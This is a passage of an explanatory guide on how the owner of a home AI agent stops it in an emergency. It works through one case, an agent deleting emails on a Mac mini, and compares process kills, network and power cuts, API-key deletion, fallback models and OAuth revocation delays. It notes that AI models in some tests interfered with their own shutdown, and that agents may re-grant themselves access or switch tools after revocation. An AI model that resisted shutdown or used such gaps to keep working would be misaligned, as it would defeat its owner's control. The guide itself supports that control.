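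Hermes also has a `hermes pause` command, which Nous Research's *CLI Commands Reference* calls a "global emergency stop". It prevents new scheduled jobs and new turns from starting until the owner resumes them, but it never ends work that has already begun. In the Mac mini example, it would hold back the seven o'clock job, but emails would keep disappearing until the owner used `/stop` or `hermes gateway stop`. The description is unfortunate because it is likely to lead people to choose `hermes pause` in an emergency, even when they need to stop work already under way.

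Making the stop more forceful can backfire. Nous Research warns Linux users against adding a line to the service settings that sends SIGKILL after every stop, because systemd also runs that line during an ordinary restart. It then kills each new gateway before it has settled and starts another, causing an endless loop and a flood of restart messages on Telegram. The Docker version of Hermes has its own supervisor inside the container, so the owner needs to stop the container or use the Hermes command.

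### Cutting the network or the power

Someone who doesn't know any of these commands can still pull out a cable.

Cutting the network works well against a hybrid agent. Without a connection, the gateway can't reach Gmail or get further decisions from the model. Any request that Google has already received will still go through, and local processes keep running, including the gateway and any script that is deleting files on the Mac mini. According to OpenClaw, some network errors could crash the gateway before version 2026.5.26, but since then it logs them as warnings and stays up, so the agent resumes when the connection returns. A fully local agent can still use its model without a connection.

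The owner can unplug the network cable and turn off Wi-Fi on the Mac, or block the machine at the router. Many home routers have a phone app for this. A Mac mini with both a cable and Wi-Fi appears on the router as two devices, and blocking one may move the traffic to the other connection.

Switching off the power ends everything on the machine at once, including containers, detached scripts and a frozen gateway. It works even on agents that ignore every signal, and it requires no technical knowledge. But every other program stops too, perhaps in the middle of writing a file. Unplugging a laptop doesn't turn it off, because it keeps running on its battery.

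| Method | What stops at once | What remains | What can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force-quitting the gateway | The gateway and its current run | Some child processes; the supervisor | The gateway within seconds, then the interrupted job |
| Stopping the service | The gateway, its runs and ordinary commands | Durable and detached commands; some containers | The gateway at the next login or boot, unless the owner has disabled it |
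| Cutting the network | Contact with cloud models, chat apps and online accounts | The gateway and all work on local files | Everything, on reconnection |
| Switching off the power | Everything on the machine | Requests that online services have already accepted; saved jobs and credentials | The gateway after the machine boots and the owner's account logs in, then the interrupted job |

The last row depends on two Mac settings. One restarts the computer after a power failure, and the other logs the owner in automatically. OpenClaw normally installs itself for one user, so it starts when that user logs in. If both settings are on, the agent starts again when the power returns, but if automatic login is off, it won't start until the user enters a password.

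These methods don't stop an agent running in the cloud or a gateway running on a rented server. They also don't undo tasks the agent has already handed to other services.

In some tests, AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, so at least one way of stopping an agent should be out of its reach. A command on the agent's own computer may not be, because the agent often works under its owner's user account. A wall socket is out of reach, and so is a smart plug, as long as the agent can't log in to the account that controls it.

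### The Mac mini with the owner at the keyboard

Suppose first that the owner is at home when the agent starts deleting 100 emails a minute. The owner notices after five minutes, takes half a minute to reach the Mac mini and open a terminal window, and takes another half minute to type:

`openclaw gateway stop --disable`

The deletions end after about six minutes and 600 emails. The helper agent in the archive folder stops with the gateway. The seven o'clock job won't run the next morning, even if the Mac reboots overnight. The Gmail credential still works, so a detached script could keep using it. Checking the mailbox will show whether emails are still disappearing.

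Force-quitting the gateway in Activity Monitor instead would take the owner about as long and stop the deletions just as quickly. But launchd would start a new gateway perhaps ten seconds later, and the agent would get its message to inspect the situation and continue. It might notice its mistake. If it didn't, and the owner was away making dinner for an hour, it could delete up to 6,000 more emails.

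Before restarting the gateway, the owner should assume that the old job is still pending. The safest course is to withdraw the agent's access to Gmail first and restore it only when the agent has dropped the job.

### The Mac mini with only a phone

In the original version of the example, the owner is in town, 20 minutes away. What the owner can do to the machine from there depends almost entirely on what they set up beforehand. The times below are assumptions, and each includes the five minutes before the owner notices.

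| Method | What the owner must have set up | Time to stop | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login | Remote Login on the Mac, a private network and a terminal app on the phone | 6.5 minutes | 650 |
| Router app | An app that can block the Mac from anywhere | 6 minutes | 600 |
| Smart plug | A plug between the Mac and the wall, with its app on the phone | 5.5 minutes | 550 |
| Going home | Nothing | 26 minutes | 2,600 |

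The three prepared methods differ by at most 100 emails, so what each leaves behind matters more than speed when choosing between them.

Remote login is the most thorough option. It lets the owner type commands on the Mac from elsewhere over SSH, a standard encrypted connection. The owner turns on Remote Login in the Mac's sharing settings and installs a private-network program such as Tailscale on the Mac and their phone, which avoids opening the Mac to the whole internet. From the phone, the owner can then run the same stop command they would use at the Mac, check that the gateway is down, and look for stray processes. The Mac has to be awake, but an owner who wants an always-on agent will usually have turned off sleep already.

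It is easy to mistype a command on a phone in a hurry, but an iPhone can store the command as a shortcut that runs over SSH with one tap. The shortcut needs to include `--force`, because OpenClaw will not stop the gateway without it when no interactive terminal is open. The owner should test the shortcut before it is needed, while the agent is doing something harmless.

A smart plug is simpler and still works if the Mac has frozen. It needs the home internet connection, so the router must not be on the same plug. Switching the power back on to inspect the damage may restart the agent, so the owner should turn off automatic login in advance and leave the power off until someone is at the machine.

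Blocking the Mac at the router is the weakest of the three options. It stops the agent from deleting emails, since every deletion has to reach Google. But it may also cut off the remote login that the owner needs to shut the agent down, as switching off the power does. Someone with all three options should therefore try remote login first, and unplug the Mac if it doesn't respond within a minute.

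## Cutting the agent off from its model

The owner in town can also cut the agent off from its model by deleting a key on the model provider's website. The agent on the Mac mini is hybrid, so it can't make new decisions if the provider refuses its requests. This model cutoff works even if the gateway ignores every message in the chat.

### What keeps running without a model

A cutoff doesn't stop a command that is already running, so its effect depends on how the agent is deleting the emails. If each command deletes 50 emails, at a rate of 100 a minute, the agent needs the model every 30 seconds to get its next command, and it can delete at most 50 more after a cutoff. But a script that is already working through 3,000 emails will delete them all.

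The gateway also keeps running. The seven o'clock job will still start the next morning but fail at its first request to the model. Once the agent can reach a model again, the job will work as before.

Cutting off the model also means the owner can no longer ask it, from the chat, to kill a background command or list what it has deleted. The `/stop` command still works because it bypasses the model, but it makes sense to send it before the cutoff anyway.

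### Deleting a key

According to Anthropic's help pages, a key's owner can disable or delete it from a menu beside the key in Anthropic's console. On OpenAI's key page, users delete a key with a trash can icon. OpenAI tells users that deleted keys cannot be used, but doesn't say how soon the deletion takes effect. One user on OpenAI's forum complained that a deleted key still worked now and then, but didn't say how long this lasted.

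In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Joe Leon of the security company Aikido measured how long Google continues to accept deleted keys. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second until Google had accepted none for several minutes. The last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after the deletion, with a median of about 16. Acceptance was erratic before that. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix".

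The delay depends on the type of key. Google's newer Gemini keys, which begin with "AQ.", stopped working after about a minute. The table applies these delays to the Mac mini example, assuming the agent uses a Gemini model and calls it for every batch of deletions. The owner takes five minutes to notice and one minute to delete the key on a phone.

| Key | Delay after deletion | Time to stop | Emails deleted |
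|---|---|---|---|
| Newer Gemini key | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 700 |
| Older Google key, shortest delay | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | 1,400 |
| Older Google key, median delay | 16 minutes | 22 minutes | 2,200 |
| Older Google key, longest delay | 23 minutes | 29 minutes | 2,900 |

Going home costs 2,600 emails, so in the worst case the owner would do better to put the phone away and leave at once.

The table is probably too pessimistic for an agent, though. Leon measured what a thief could do with a stolen key, and a thief keeps trying after a refusal. If Google accepts 79% of requests, and each one succeeds or fails independently, the chance that ten in a row get through is about 9%. According to OpenClaw's documentation on model failover, if the program detects that the key is no longer valid, it sets the key aside for ten minutes before trying it again. With an older Google key, that second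 attempt could still succeed.

Some owners connect their agent through a monthly subscription instead of a key. The agent program then holds its own login, so signing out of the provider's website in a browser may not end it. The owner has to remove the agent's access in the account settings. Even then, a short-lived access token may keep working until it expires.

### Spending limits

An OpenAI spend alert notifies the owner but doesn't stop the agent. A hard limit makes requests fail once the month's spending reaches a set amount, but only if the owner has turned on enforcement. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that enforcement is "not instantaneous" but gives no figure.

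Google introduced monthly spending caps for individual projects in March 2026 (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). According to Google's *Billing*, spending data can lag by up to around ten minutes, and agent sessions can run past the cap. Google also sells prepaid credit. When it runs out, every key on that billing account stops working, though sometimes late enough to leave a negative balance. If the owner has turned on automatic top-ups, this cutoff won't happen.

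These limits protect the owner's bill much better than they protect the mailbox. The Next Web (2026) puts the cost of running OpenClaw autonomously for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000 if the owner pays by use. Even at $1,000 a day, an unused $100 limit would last 2.4 hours, long enough to delete 14,400 emails. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports costs of only $25 to $50 a day for its writer, a self-described demanding user. At that rate, the limit would last two to four days.

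In an emergency, the owner could lower the limit to less than the agent has already spent. With Google, deleting a newer key is faster because the limit may lag by ten minutes. A limit can also lift by itself. OpenAI's resets with the next monthly cycle, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an error message that gives the time access will resume. If the owner relies on a spending limit and forgets about the agent, it may start working again on the first of the month.

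### When providers blocked OpenClaw

A provider can refuse requests from a single key, account or kind of program, or requests for a particular model. In 2026 Google and Anthropic both restricted OpenClaw users, citing capacity.

In mid-February Google began blocking people who ran OpenClaw through Antigravity, its coding product. A post on Google's developer forum, *[Urgent] Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity*, complains of immediate suspensions, with a "forbidden" error instead of the warning the author expected. The author suspected that Google was identifying the program by the signature it sent with each request. According to VentureBeat, Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind said this use had badly degraded the service for others and Google had needed a way to shut it off quickly. A running agent would have hit the error the next time it called the model.

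Some users wrote online that they had lost access to their whole Google accounts, while Google said it had cut off only Antigravity. If someone's agent were out of control in Gmail, locking the whole account would also keep the owner out of the mailbox. Google later reinstated the affected users.

Anthropic had started identifying outside programs earlier in the year to keep them from using subscriptions meant for its own coding agent, Claude Code. In early April it stopped covering OpenClaw under Claude subscriptions. People could still log in with their Claude accounts, but they had to buy extra usage or switch to an API key, according to The Decoder. The Forrester writer's assistant was therefore billed by use. An agent whose owner missed the announcement and had no extra usage would presumably have stopped mid-task.

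In May, Anthropic let outside agents back onto its paid plans, with a separate monthly credit for their use, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. The two models share an underlying system, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners had access to it.

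| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | The written order arrives |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers a test message for the last time |
| 9:59 pm | Anthropic's service refuses the next test message |

The phone call and the 90 minutes come from an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The time of the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The last two entries come from Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute until it failed.

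According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off every user, including Americans, because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back a few days sooner.

A provider can probably cut off a model within minutes of deciding to. Willison's access disappeared between two attempts a minute apart, and the refusal came back within about a second. But the decision took much longer on June 12. Willison lost access nearly nine hours after the phone call and more than four and a half hours after the written order, and Anthropic spent part of that time disputing the decision with officials.

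Some agents using Fable 5 may have kept running that night. Willison received an error message that the model was not available, with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8 instead. An agent program can make that kind of switch automatically.

### How an agent switches to another model

OpenClaw's owner can list fallback models for the program to use when the main one fails. By OpenClaw's current documentation, a failed request leads to these steps:

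1. For a temporary fault, the program tries the same model again.
2. It tries any other key or login it holds for the same provider.
3. It moves to the next model on the fallback list, which can belong to a different provider.
4. If every option fails, it reports the failure to the owner.

A revoked key, exhausted credit or a missing model can each make the agent switch to its fallback model. An agent that used Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback could have worked through the night of June 12 with hardly a pause. It would also have returned to Fable 5 by itself on July 1, because OpenClaw tries the main model first at the start of each turn.

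OpenClaw's developers built this for outages, where it is useful. But like the process supervisor that restarts a killed gateway, the program can't distinguish a fault from an owner's attempt to stop the agent. OpenClaw announces a switch in the chat, except in group chats. An owner who deletes a key and then sees the notice knows that the cutoff has failed.

To cut the agent off, the owner has to delete every key it can fall back on. If the agent has keys at three providers and each takes a minute to delete, this takes two minutes longer than deleting one key, enough time for the agent to get through another 200 emails. The owner can avoid this by leaving the fallback list empty from the start. Choosing a model with `/model` also stops the agent from switching to another, but only in that conversation. The seven o'clock job would still use the fallback list unless the owner had given the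 job an empty list of its own.

A provider trying to halt a dangerous OpenClaw job would do better to refuse a request on policy grounds than to block the key. OpenClaw normally ends the turn after such a refusal and doesn't try an unrelated model, though it may retry some requests once with another OpenAI model if OpenAI refused them as cybersecurity risks. The owner's next message would still start a new turn.

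### When the model runs at home

A fully local agent has no provider to cut it off. Its owner downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and runs it on the computer with a program such as Ollama. The developer can't recall those files. The owner can still cut the agent off from its model by quitting Ollama, but has to be at the machine or logged in to it remotely. A local model can also serve as the fallback for a cloud model, so the agent can keep working after its owner deletes every key.

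The number of agents that escape a cutoff in this way depends on how good such models are. During the June dispute, Anthropic gave several other models the software from the Amazon report, and they found the same security flaws as Fable 5. One of them, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also reproduced the attack code that Fable 5 had written for one of the flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing that the report didn't justify withdrawing Fable 5. The flaws were also fairly simple, so the test doesn't show that the two models are equally capable in general. Moonshot has since released newer models.

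Few people could run Kimi at home, however. The original Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than a Mac mini has. OpenClaw's documentation gives the example of a much smaller model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Compressed the same way, it needs about 13.5 gigabytes plus some working space, which a well-equipped Mac mini can provide.

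A model of that size is weaker than the best cloud models, but emptying a mailbox takes much less skill than finding security flaws. A weaker model may even be more likely to misjudge what counts as a newsletter. It is unclear how many owners run their agents on local models, but costs of $25 to $50 a day and sudden blocks both give them a reason to. After Google's February restrictions, VentureBeat advised businesses to favour agent software that can run locally. When a provider cuts off paying customers to save capacity, some may switch to local models, and the provider could then no longer stop their agents in an emergency.

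### What the provider can see

The provider could often tell that a hybrid agent is deleting emails by looking at the requests and tool results that reach the model, but it would have much more trouble telling whether the owner wants them deleted.

In Yue's case, the provider may have had only a record of an agent tidying an inbox, while the evidence of a problem was still on the Mac mini. If Yue's explanation is right, compaction had removed the order to wait from the text sent to the model. If OpenClaw was also holding new messages until the end of the turn, the provider hadn't yet received "STOP OPENCLAW" either. Once a script is running by itself, the provider receives nothing until the script returns a result.

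Providers stop some requests automatically. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests to Fable 5 and block those that look like dangerous cybersecurity work. It sets them cautiously, so they also block many harmless requests. Unwanted deletions would be harder to filter, because an order to delete 3,000 newsletters looks the same whether or not the agent has chosen the right 3,000. An equally cautious filter for deletions would interrupt many clean-ups that people had asked for.

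A provider can be slow to recognise harm even when its own agents cause it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. OpenAI may monitor its customers differently from its experiments, but it knows much less about what a customer's agent is supposed to be doing.

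The provider's speed is therefore most useful when the owner decides whether to stop the agent. The owner knows that the email deletions are wrong and can delete the agent's key, so that the provider refuses its requests without anyone having to interpret its behaviour. Deleting the key doesn't stop scripts that are already running or agents that use a local model. Both need Google to accept each deletion, so the owner can stop them by withdrawing their access to Gmail.

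## Revoking the agent's access to accounts

The owner can withdraw the agent's access to Gmail from a phone in about a minute. This lasts longer than killing the gateway, because the agent normally regains access only if the owner grants it again.

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the kind of credential and how the service checks it. An agent may have several ways into the same account, and the owner has to close each one.

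### How an agent gets into an account

Agents often connect to services such as Gmail through OAuth, a standard that lets an app use an account without having the owner's password. The owner logs in to Google, sees a list of the permissions the agent is requesting, and agrees. This approval is called a grant. Google then issues two tokens. The agent program sends the short-lived access token with each request. When that token expires, the program uses the longer-lived refresh token to get a new one, so the owner doesn't have to log in every hour.

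A grant can cover only part of an account. An app with access only to Google Calendar, for example, can't open the owner's photos or contacts. But Google warns that an app with permission to manage data can also edit and delete it.

Other services issue API keys, and Telegram issues a similar secret, called a bot token, for the bot the agent chats through. The agent may also have a saved password or access to a browser that is already logged in. When the user logs in, the website stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, and any program that controls the browser can then act as the user.

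| Credential | Where the owner revokes it | From a phone? | What else the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant | The service's list of linked apps | Yes | Nothing, unless other tools use the same grant |
| API key | The key page of the service that issued it | Usually, in a browser | Any other program that uses the key |
| Telegram bot token | BotFather, Telegram's own bot for managing bots | Yes | The chat with the agent, including `/stop` |
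| Saved password | The service's security settings, by changing the password | Yes | Possibly logins on other devices |
| Browser session | The service's list of devices, or a button to sign out everywhere | Yes | The owner's own login in that browser |

To reach the Google settings, an Android user opens Settings, taps Google and then "Manage your Google Account". An iPhone user finds the same option by tapping the profile picture in the Google app, according to TechPP (2023). According to Google, the user then opens the linked apps page, selects "Access to your Google Account", chooses the app, and taps "See details", "Remove access" and "Confirm".

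The owner can easily remove the wrong link, because the same page also lists apps that the owner signs in to with Google and apps whose data Google can read. Deleting either of those links leaves the agent's access to Gmail intact. The agent may also be listed under the name of the tool that connects it to Gmail, so the owner should look up that name before an emergency.

If the agent has several accounts, the owner should usually revoke its access to the mailbox first. Many services send login codes and password resets by email, so an agent that can read the mailbox may be able to get back into other accounts. The owner should revoke the Telegram token last, since they may still want to send `/stop`.

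### What a revocation makes invalid

The rules for revoking OAuth tokens are in an internet standard known as RFC 7009, which Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) set out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*. It works as follows:

1. An app sends a token to the authorization server, the part of the service that issues tokens, and asks the server to revoke it.
2. The server checks that the token belongs to that app.
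3. The server invalidates the token. This should happen immediately, although the standard accepts that some of the service's machines may learn of it later than others.
4. Depending on its policy, the server also invalidates related tokens.
5. The server confirms the revocation. It gives the same reply if the token was already invalid.

Under the standard, the app makes this request, for instance when its user logs out or uninstalls it. An owner who no longer trusts the app can revoke its access from the service's account page instead. The standard allows for this but leaves the details to each service. The account page makes revocation an out-of-band stop, because an agent that ignores its owner can't be relied on to request the revocation of its own tokens.

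Step 4 matters most to the owner. Services that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. If a service can do both, revoking a refresh token should also invalidate every access token issued under the same grant. Revoking an access token may also revoke the refresh token, but it doesn't have to. If the refresh token stays valid, the agent can use it to get another access token. MyFitnessPal's *Revoking Tokens* describes a policy of revoking both tokens when either is revoked, though the service may accept revoked tokens for "a brief period".

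If the helper agent in the archive folder uses tokens from the same Gmail grant, it should lose access along with the main agent. But the agent may have used one credential to create another that doesn't depend on the first. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that revoking a token doesn't account for such credentials, or for work a service has already accepted. According to Leon, the researcher Eduard Agavriloae showed that an Amazon Web Services key kept working for four seconds after it was deleted, long enough to create new credentials.

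### Why a revoked token may still work

An access token can be either a reference or self-contained. A reference token is a string that means nothing by itself, so the service has to look it up with the authorization server each time an app presents it, and the lookup can show that the token is no longer valid. A self-contained token includes its permissions and expiry time, with a digital signature to prevent forgery. The service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. This is faster, but a service that relies on this check alone will accept a revoked token until it expires.

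Google's tokens for user accounts are valid for one hour. Removing the app's access revokes them, and they typically stop working within a few seconds, though this may vary, according to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023).

Microsoft's work and school accounts use a login system called Entra ID, which issues self-contained tokens. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a blog post from the security company ERNW, explains that an administrator who revokes a user's sessions invalidates only the refresh tokens. Without further measures, an access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes. Even deleting the account may not end access sooner. Microsoft writes that its Azure DevOps service could take up to an hour to detect the deletion because it waited for the token to expire.

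Entra doesn't support RFC 7009 or the standard way for a service to check whether a token is still valid. According to Insinuator, Microsoft's reason is that an extra check for every request would cost too much. Microsoft also tried shorter-lived tokens, but found that they made its services less reliable.

The difference is large in the Mac mini example. Suppose the agent's access token lasts 60 minutes and is 20 minutes old when the owner revokes the grant. The owner needed five minutes to notice the deletions and one minute to find the right page, so 600 emails are already gone. If the service doesn't check for revocation, the agent can't get a new token but can use the old one until it expires:

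remaining life = 60 − 20 = 40 minutes

further deletions = 40 × 100 = 4,000 emails

| How the service checks the token | Delay after revocation | Time to stop | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the authorization server each time | A few seconds | About 6 minutes | About 600 |
| Checks only the signature and expiry time | 40 minutes | 46 minutes | 4,600 |

In the second case, going home would have been better, though the agent would still have got through 2,600 emails. But the owner can't see how old the token is. If its age is random, it has 30 minutes left on average, and a two-in-three chance of having more than 20. Someone who doesn't know how a service checks its tokens should therefore revoke the grant and then head home, though with Gmail the trip is probably unnecessary.

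### Signals between services

Microsoft uses Continuous Access Evaluation to shorten the delay. Entra notifies a service when something important happens to an account, and the service then rejects the account's tokens even if they haven't expired. Microsoft aims for this to happen almost immediately but says it can take up to 15 minutes.

Insinuator tested four Microsoft services by triggering each kind of event three times and then sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused. Three measurements are too few for precise figures, but the services clearly differed:

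| Credential or service | Delay before access ended | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google service account key (used by programs rather than people) | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| SharePoint and Teams, with signals | Mostly 10–40 seconds | Insinuator |
| Exchange Online (email), with signals | Often up to 5 minutes | Insinuator |
| Entra access tokens, without signals | Up to 90 minutes | Insinuator |

An agent sending 100 emails a minute would send another 500 during the five-minute delay at Exchange Online. That is still much better than waiting for the token to expire.

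However, few of the services an agent might be using support these signals. Insinuator examined tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33 supported the signals. The program that requests a token must also ask for the kind that responds to them, and even Microsoft's own programs often don't. If an agent program's developers never added this request, it gets ordinary tokens, which don't respond to the signals.

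Microsoft's list of events includes changing the password, disabling the account and having an administrator revoke all the user's refresh tokens, but not removing a single app. An employee who wants to stop one agent would therefore have to change their password or call the IT department to get the faster cutoff.

The signals can also prolong an agent's access. Because Microsoft relies on them to end access early, it lets some of these tokens last up to 28 hours instead of about one. Only 7 of the 33 services in Insinuator's test issued such long tokens, but an agent with one could still have access the next day if the event isn't on the list.

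Companies can also send signals to each other. Google publishes a format that a service linked to a Google account can use to report that it has revoked a particular token. Such messages help only if the receiving company acts on them. Outside developers can't connect a service to Microsoft's system because it has no public interface for doing so.

Delays also vary within one company in ways an owner couldn't predict. Google's older API keys took up to 23 minutes to stop working, whether they gave access to Gemini, Maps or the database service BigQuery. Google had declined to fix this, but Leon later added that Google had reopened the report on May 22, 2026, as a P0 bug, its label for the most urgent problems.

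### When the agent uses the owner's browser

OAuth at least gives the agent its own entry on the list of linked apps. An agent that works in the owner's browser has no such entry, because the website receives the same cookie from the same computer whether the owner or the agent clicks "Delete".

By default, OpenClaw uses a separate browser profile with an orange tint, according to its documentation on browser logins. If the owner logs in to Gmail there, they can end that session without logging out of their everyday browser. But OpenClaw can also use the owner's everyday Chrome in two ways. In one, Chrome shows a permission prompt the first time the agent connects, so someone has to be at the computer. The other uses a browser extension and shows no such prompt. The documentation recommends it for when the owner is away, but then nobody may be there to see what the agent does.

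*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes such an agent's actions as nearly impossible to tell from its owner's. A website therefore can't block only the agent, even if the owner asks. The owner has to end the whole session separately on every site the agent might use.

Revoking access can be slow. Microsoft offers owners of personal accounts a "Sign out everywhere" button that works on everything except Xbox consoles, but it may take up to 24 hours, and Microsoft doesn't give a typical time. If it took the full 24 hours, an agent deleting 100 emails a minute could delete 144,000, more than most people have.

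Signing out may not be enough either, because the agent may be able to log in again if Chrome has saved the password. The owner should therefore change the password before ending the sessions. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on a device, help only if the site doesn't also accept a password. When OpenClaw runs its browser without a visible window, it dismisses some passkey requests so that the site can offer another way to log in.

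An agent can also get around an OAuth revocation through an open browser session. After the owner removes its Gmail grant, the agent could keep deleting emails on Gmail's website. It could in principle also open Google's permission page and approve a new grant for itself. Neither requires bad intent, since a model that gets an error from one tool will often try another. An owner who has let the agent use their everyday browser needs to end that session as well as remove the grant.

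Changing the password doesn't reliably replace either step. Chun and Winser (2016) announced in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* that a password change would revoke mail apps' tokens for people with company Google accounts. The same may not happen for personal accounts, and removing the app directly is just as quick.

One proposal, Web Bot Auth, would let an agent cryptographically sign its web requests, so websites could recognise the agent and block it without locking out the owner. South describes it as a way for responsible agents to identify themselves. It is weak as an off switch because an agent program that doesn't sign its requests would still look like the owner.

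### What companies have and home users lack

South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for agents that pass their authority on to other agents. Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits contribute to the difficulty by letting an agent make a more limited copy of its token for a helper without contacting the issuer. This helps keep the helper's permissions narrow, but if the owner then revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear way to revoke the copies immediately, especially if the helper has made copies for its own helpers. The problem is less serious for the Mac mini, where one Google grant covers the mailbox and Google can reject every token issued under it.

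The paper also distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which means permanently removing an agent's identity and everything it was entitled to. An agent whose tokens have been revoked may still be registered with a service that trusts it, and someone could later give it new tokens.

In a company, South would treat the agent much like an employee who leaves:

1. The company deletes the agent's identity from its central login system, which invalidates its credentials.
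2. The login system notifies all connected services.
3. Those services remove the agent from their lists of who may do what.
4. The company transfers or shuts down anything the agent owned.

For consumers, South says only that the user starts the process, for example by deleting a custom agent or revoking its permissions. Home users have no central login system that lists every account the agent can use. If revoking access takes a minute for each of ten accounts, the last one stays open for ten minutes, and any account the user has forgotten stays open indefinitely. A company can give this job to staff who have practised it, but a home user may have to do it alone on a phone while the agent is still deleting emails.

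Two of the tools South recommends, shared signals and a command that tells a service to end a user's session, could also work between consumer services, so missing standards aren't the main reason for this gap. Somebody would still have to offer home users a single page that lists an agent's accounts and sends the signals.

### Giving the agent less access in the first place

The simplest precaution is to give the agent its own accounts. If it has its own email account, the owner can lock it without losing access to their own mail, and the service's records show which actions were the agent's. But an agent with only its own mailbox can't tidy the owner's. It could sort newsletters that the owner forwards, but the originals would remain in the owner's inbox.

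For a job like the newsletter clean-up, narrow permissions are more practical. Gmail has a permission that lets an app move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently. With only that permission, the agent on the Mac mini could still remove 100 emails a minute from the inbox, but the owner could easily restore them afterwards, so the off switch would not need to be quick.

Permissions can also be narrow in time. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studies what happens when an agent needs access for one part of a job and keeps it for the rest. Santos-Grueiro's program, Portico, sits between a coding agent and its tools and gives out temporary permissions under rules that someone writes beforehand. In one example, the agent has to carry a change from one file into a second:

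1. At the start, the agent can use only the first file and its tests.
2. When it asks for the second file, Portico finds that the rules allow this and gives it a temporary permission.
3. The agent edits the second file and the tests pass.
4. Portico withdraws the permission and rejects any attempt to use it again.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the tasks equally well. When the agent tried to reuse a permission after its part of the job was over, Portico rejected all ten attempts, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate check of six forbidden changes to files, Portico blocked all six and the other version allowed them all.

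The program rejected expired permissions, as it was designed to do. The more useful finding is that withdrawing permissions didn't stop the agent from finishing its work, although the tests were small and covered only programming. The approach also requires someone to write rules for each task and route every tool through Portico.

On the Mac mini, a system like this could let the agent delete emails during one clean-up and withdraw that permission at the end, so the seven o'clock job couldn't use it the next morning. But the system wouldn't have saved the newsletters, because the agent deleted them while it still had permission.

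Limiting the number of actions would have helped more. South suggests credentials that work for a fixed number of operations, because an agent can do a lot before a time limit expires. At the Mac mini's pace, a one-hour token allows 6,000 deletions. A credential good for 200 would run out after two minutes, before the owner had noticed a problem. However, the owner would have to approve each new batch of 200 emails, and someone who does this often enough will start approving without looking.

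### Credentials that lapse and secrets the agent never sees

A credential can also expire unless something keeps renewing it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, describes a method by Deochake and colleagues in which a helper agent's authority depends on regular signals from the agent that started it. If the first agent stops, the helper's authority ends within a fixed time. With this method, killing the gateway on the Mac mini would also cut off a helper running elsewhere, even if the owner had forgotten about it.

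The weakness is that an agent can misbehave while running normally. As long as the main agent is running, it keeps renewing the helper's authority, and if launchd restarts the gateway, the renewals may begin again. For an emergency stop, renewal should depend on something only the owner controls, such as a phone app that prompts the owner every hour to let the agent continue. If the owner was asleep or had no signal, the agent would lose its access, which is safer but unsuitable for an agent meant to work through the night.

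A broker is a separate program that holds the real passwords and keys and gives the agent only a substitute. To delete an email, the agent sends the broker a request with the substitute. The broker checks whether the agent is allowed to do this and, if so, replaces the substitute with the real credential and forwards the request to Gmail. South recommends a similar arrangement for companies whose older services accept only simple API keys.

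The owner can then stop the agent at the broker, without visiting ten account pages or waiting for ten services to react. The agent has never had the real credentials, so it can't use them to bypass the broker. A broker could also refuse further deletions after 200, even if Gmail has no such limit.

If the broker runs on the Mac mini under the same user account as the agent, the agent may be able to read its files and take the real credentials. It is better on another machine, or at least under a user account that the agent can't enter. The owner also needs to be able to reach it from a phone. A broker that holds the credentials for every account is an attractive target for thieves, so a home-made one may add more risk than it removes. Of the designs described here, a broker would still be the most useful for a company to build for home users, because it replaces a long list of revocations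 with one.

### Files on the computer

Revoking access to online accounts does not protect files on the computer. If the agent on the Mac mini is deleting family photos from the disk, the owner has to stop the process or cut the power.

An agent that has lost access to an online account may still be able to delete files there if the Mac synchronises them. Suppose the photos are in a folder that Google Drive's desktop program copies to the cloud. When the agent deletes one from the disk, the Drive program may delete the online copy too, using its own login. Removing the agent's access to Google doesn't affect that login.

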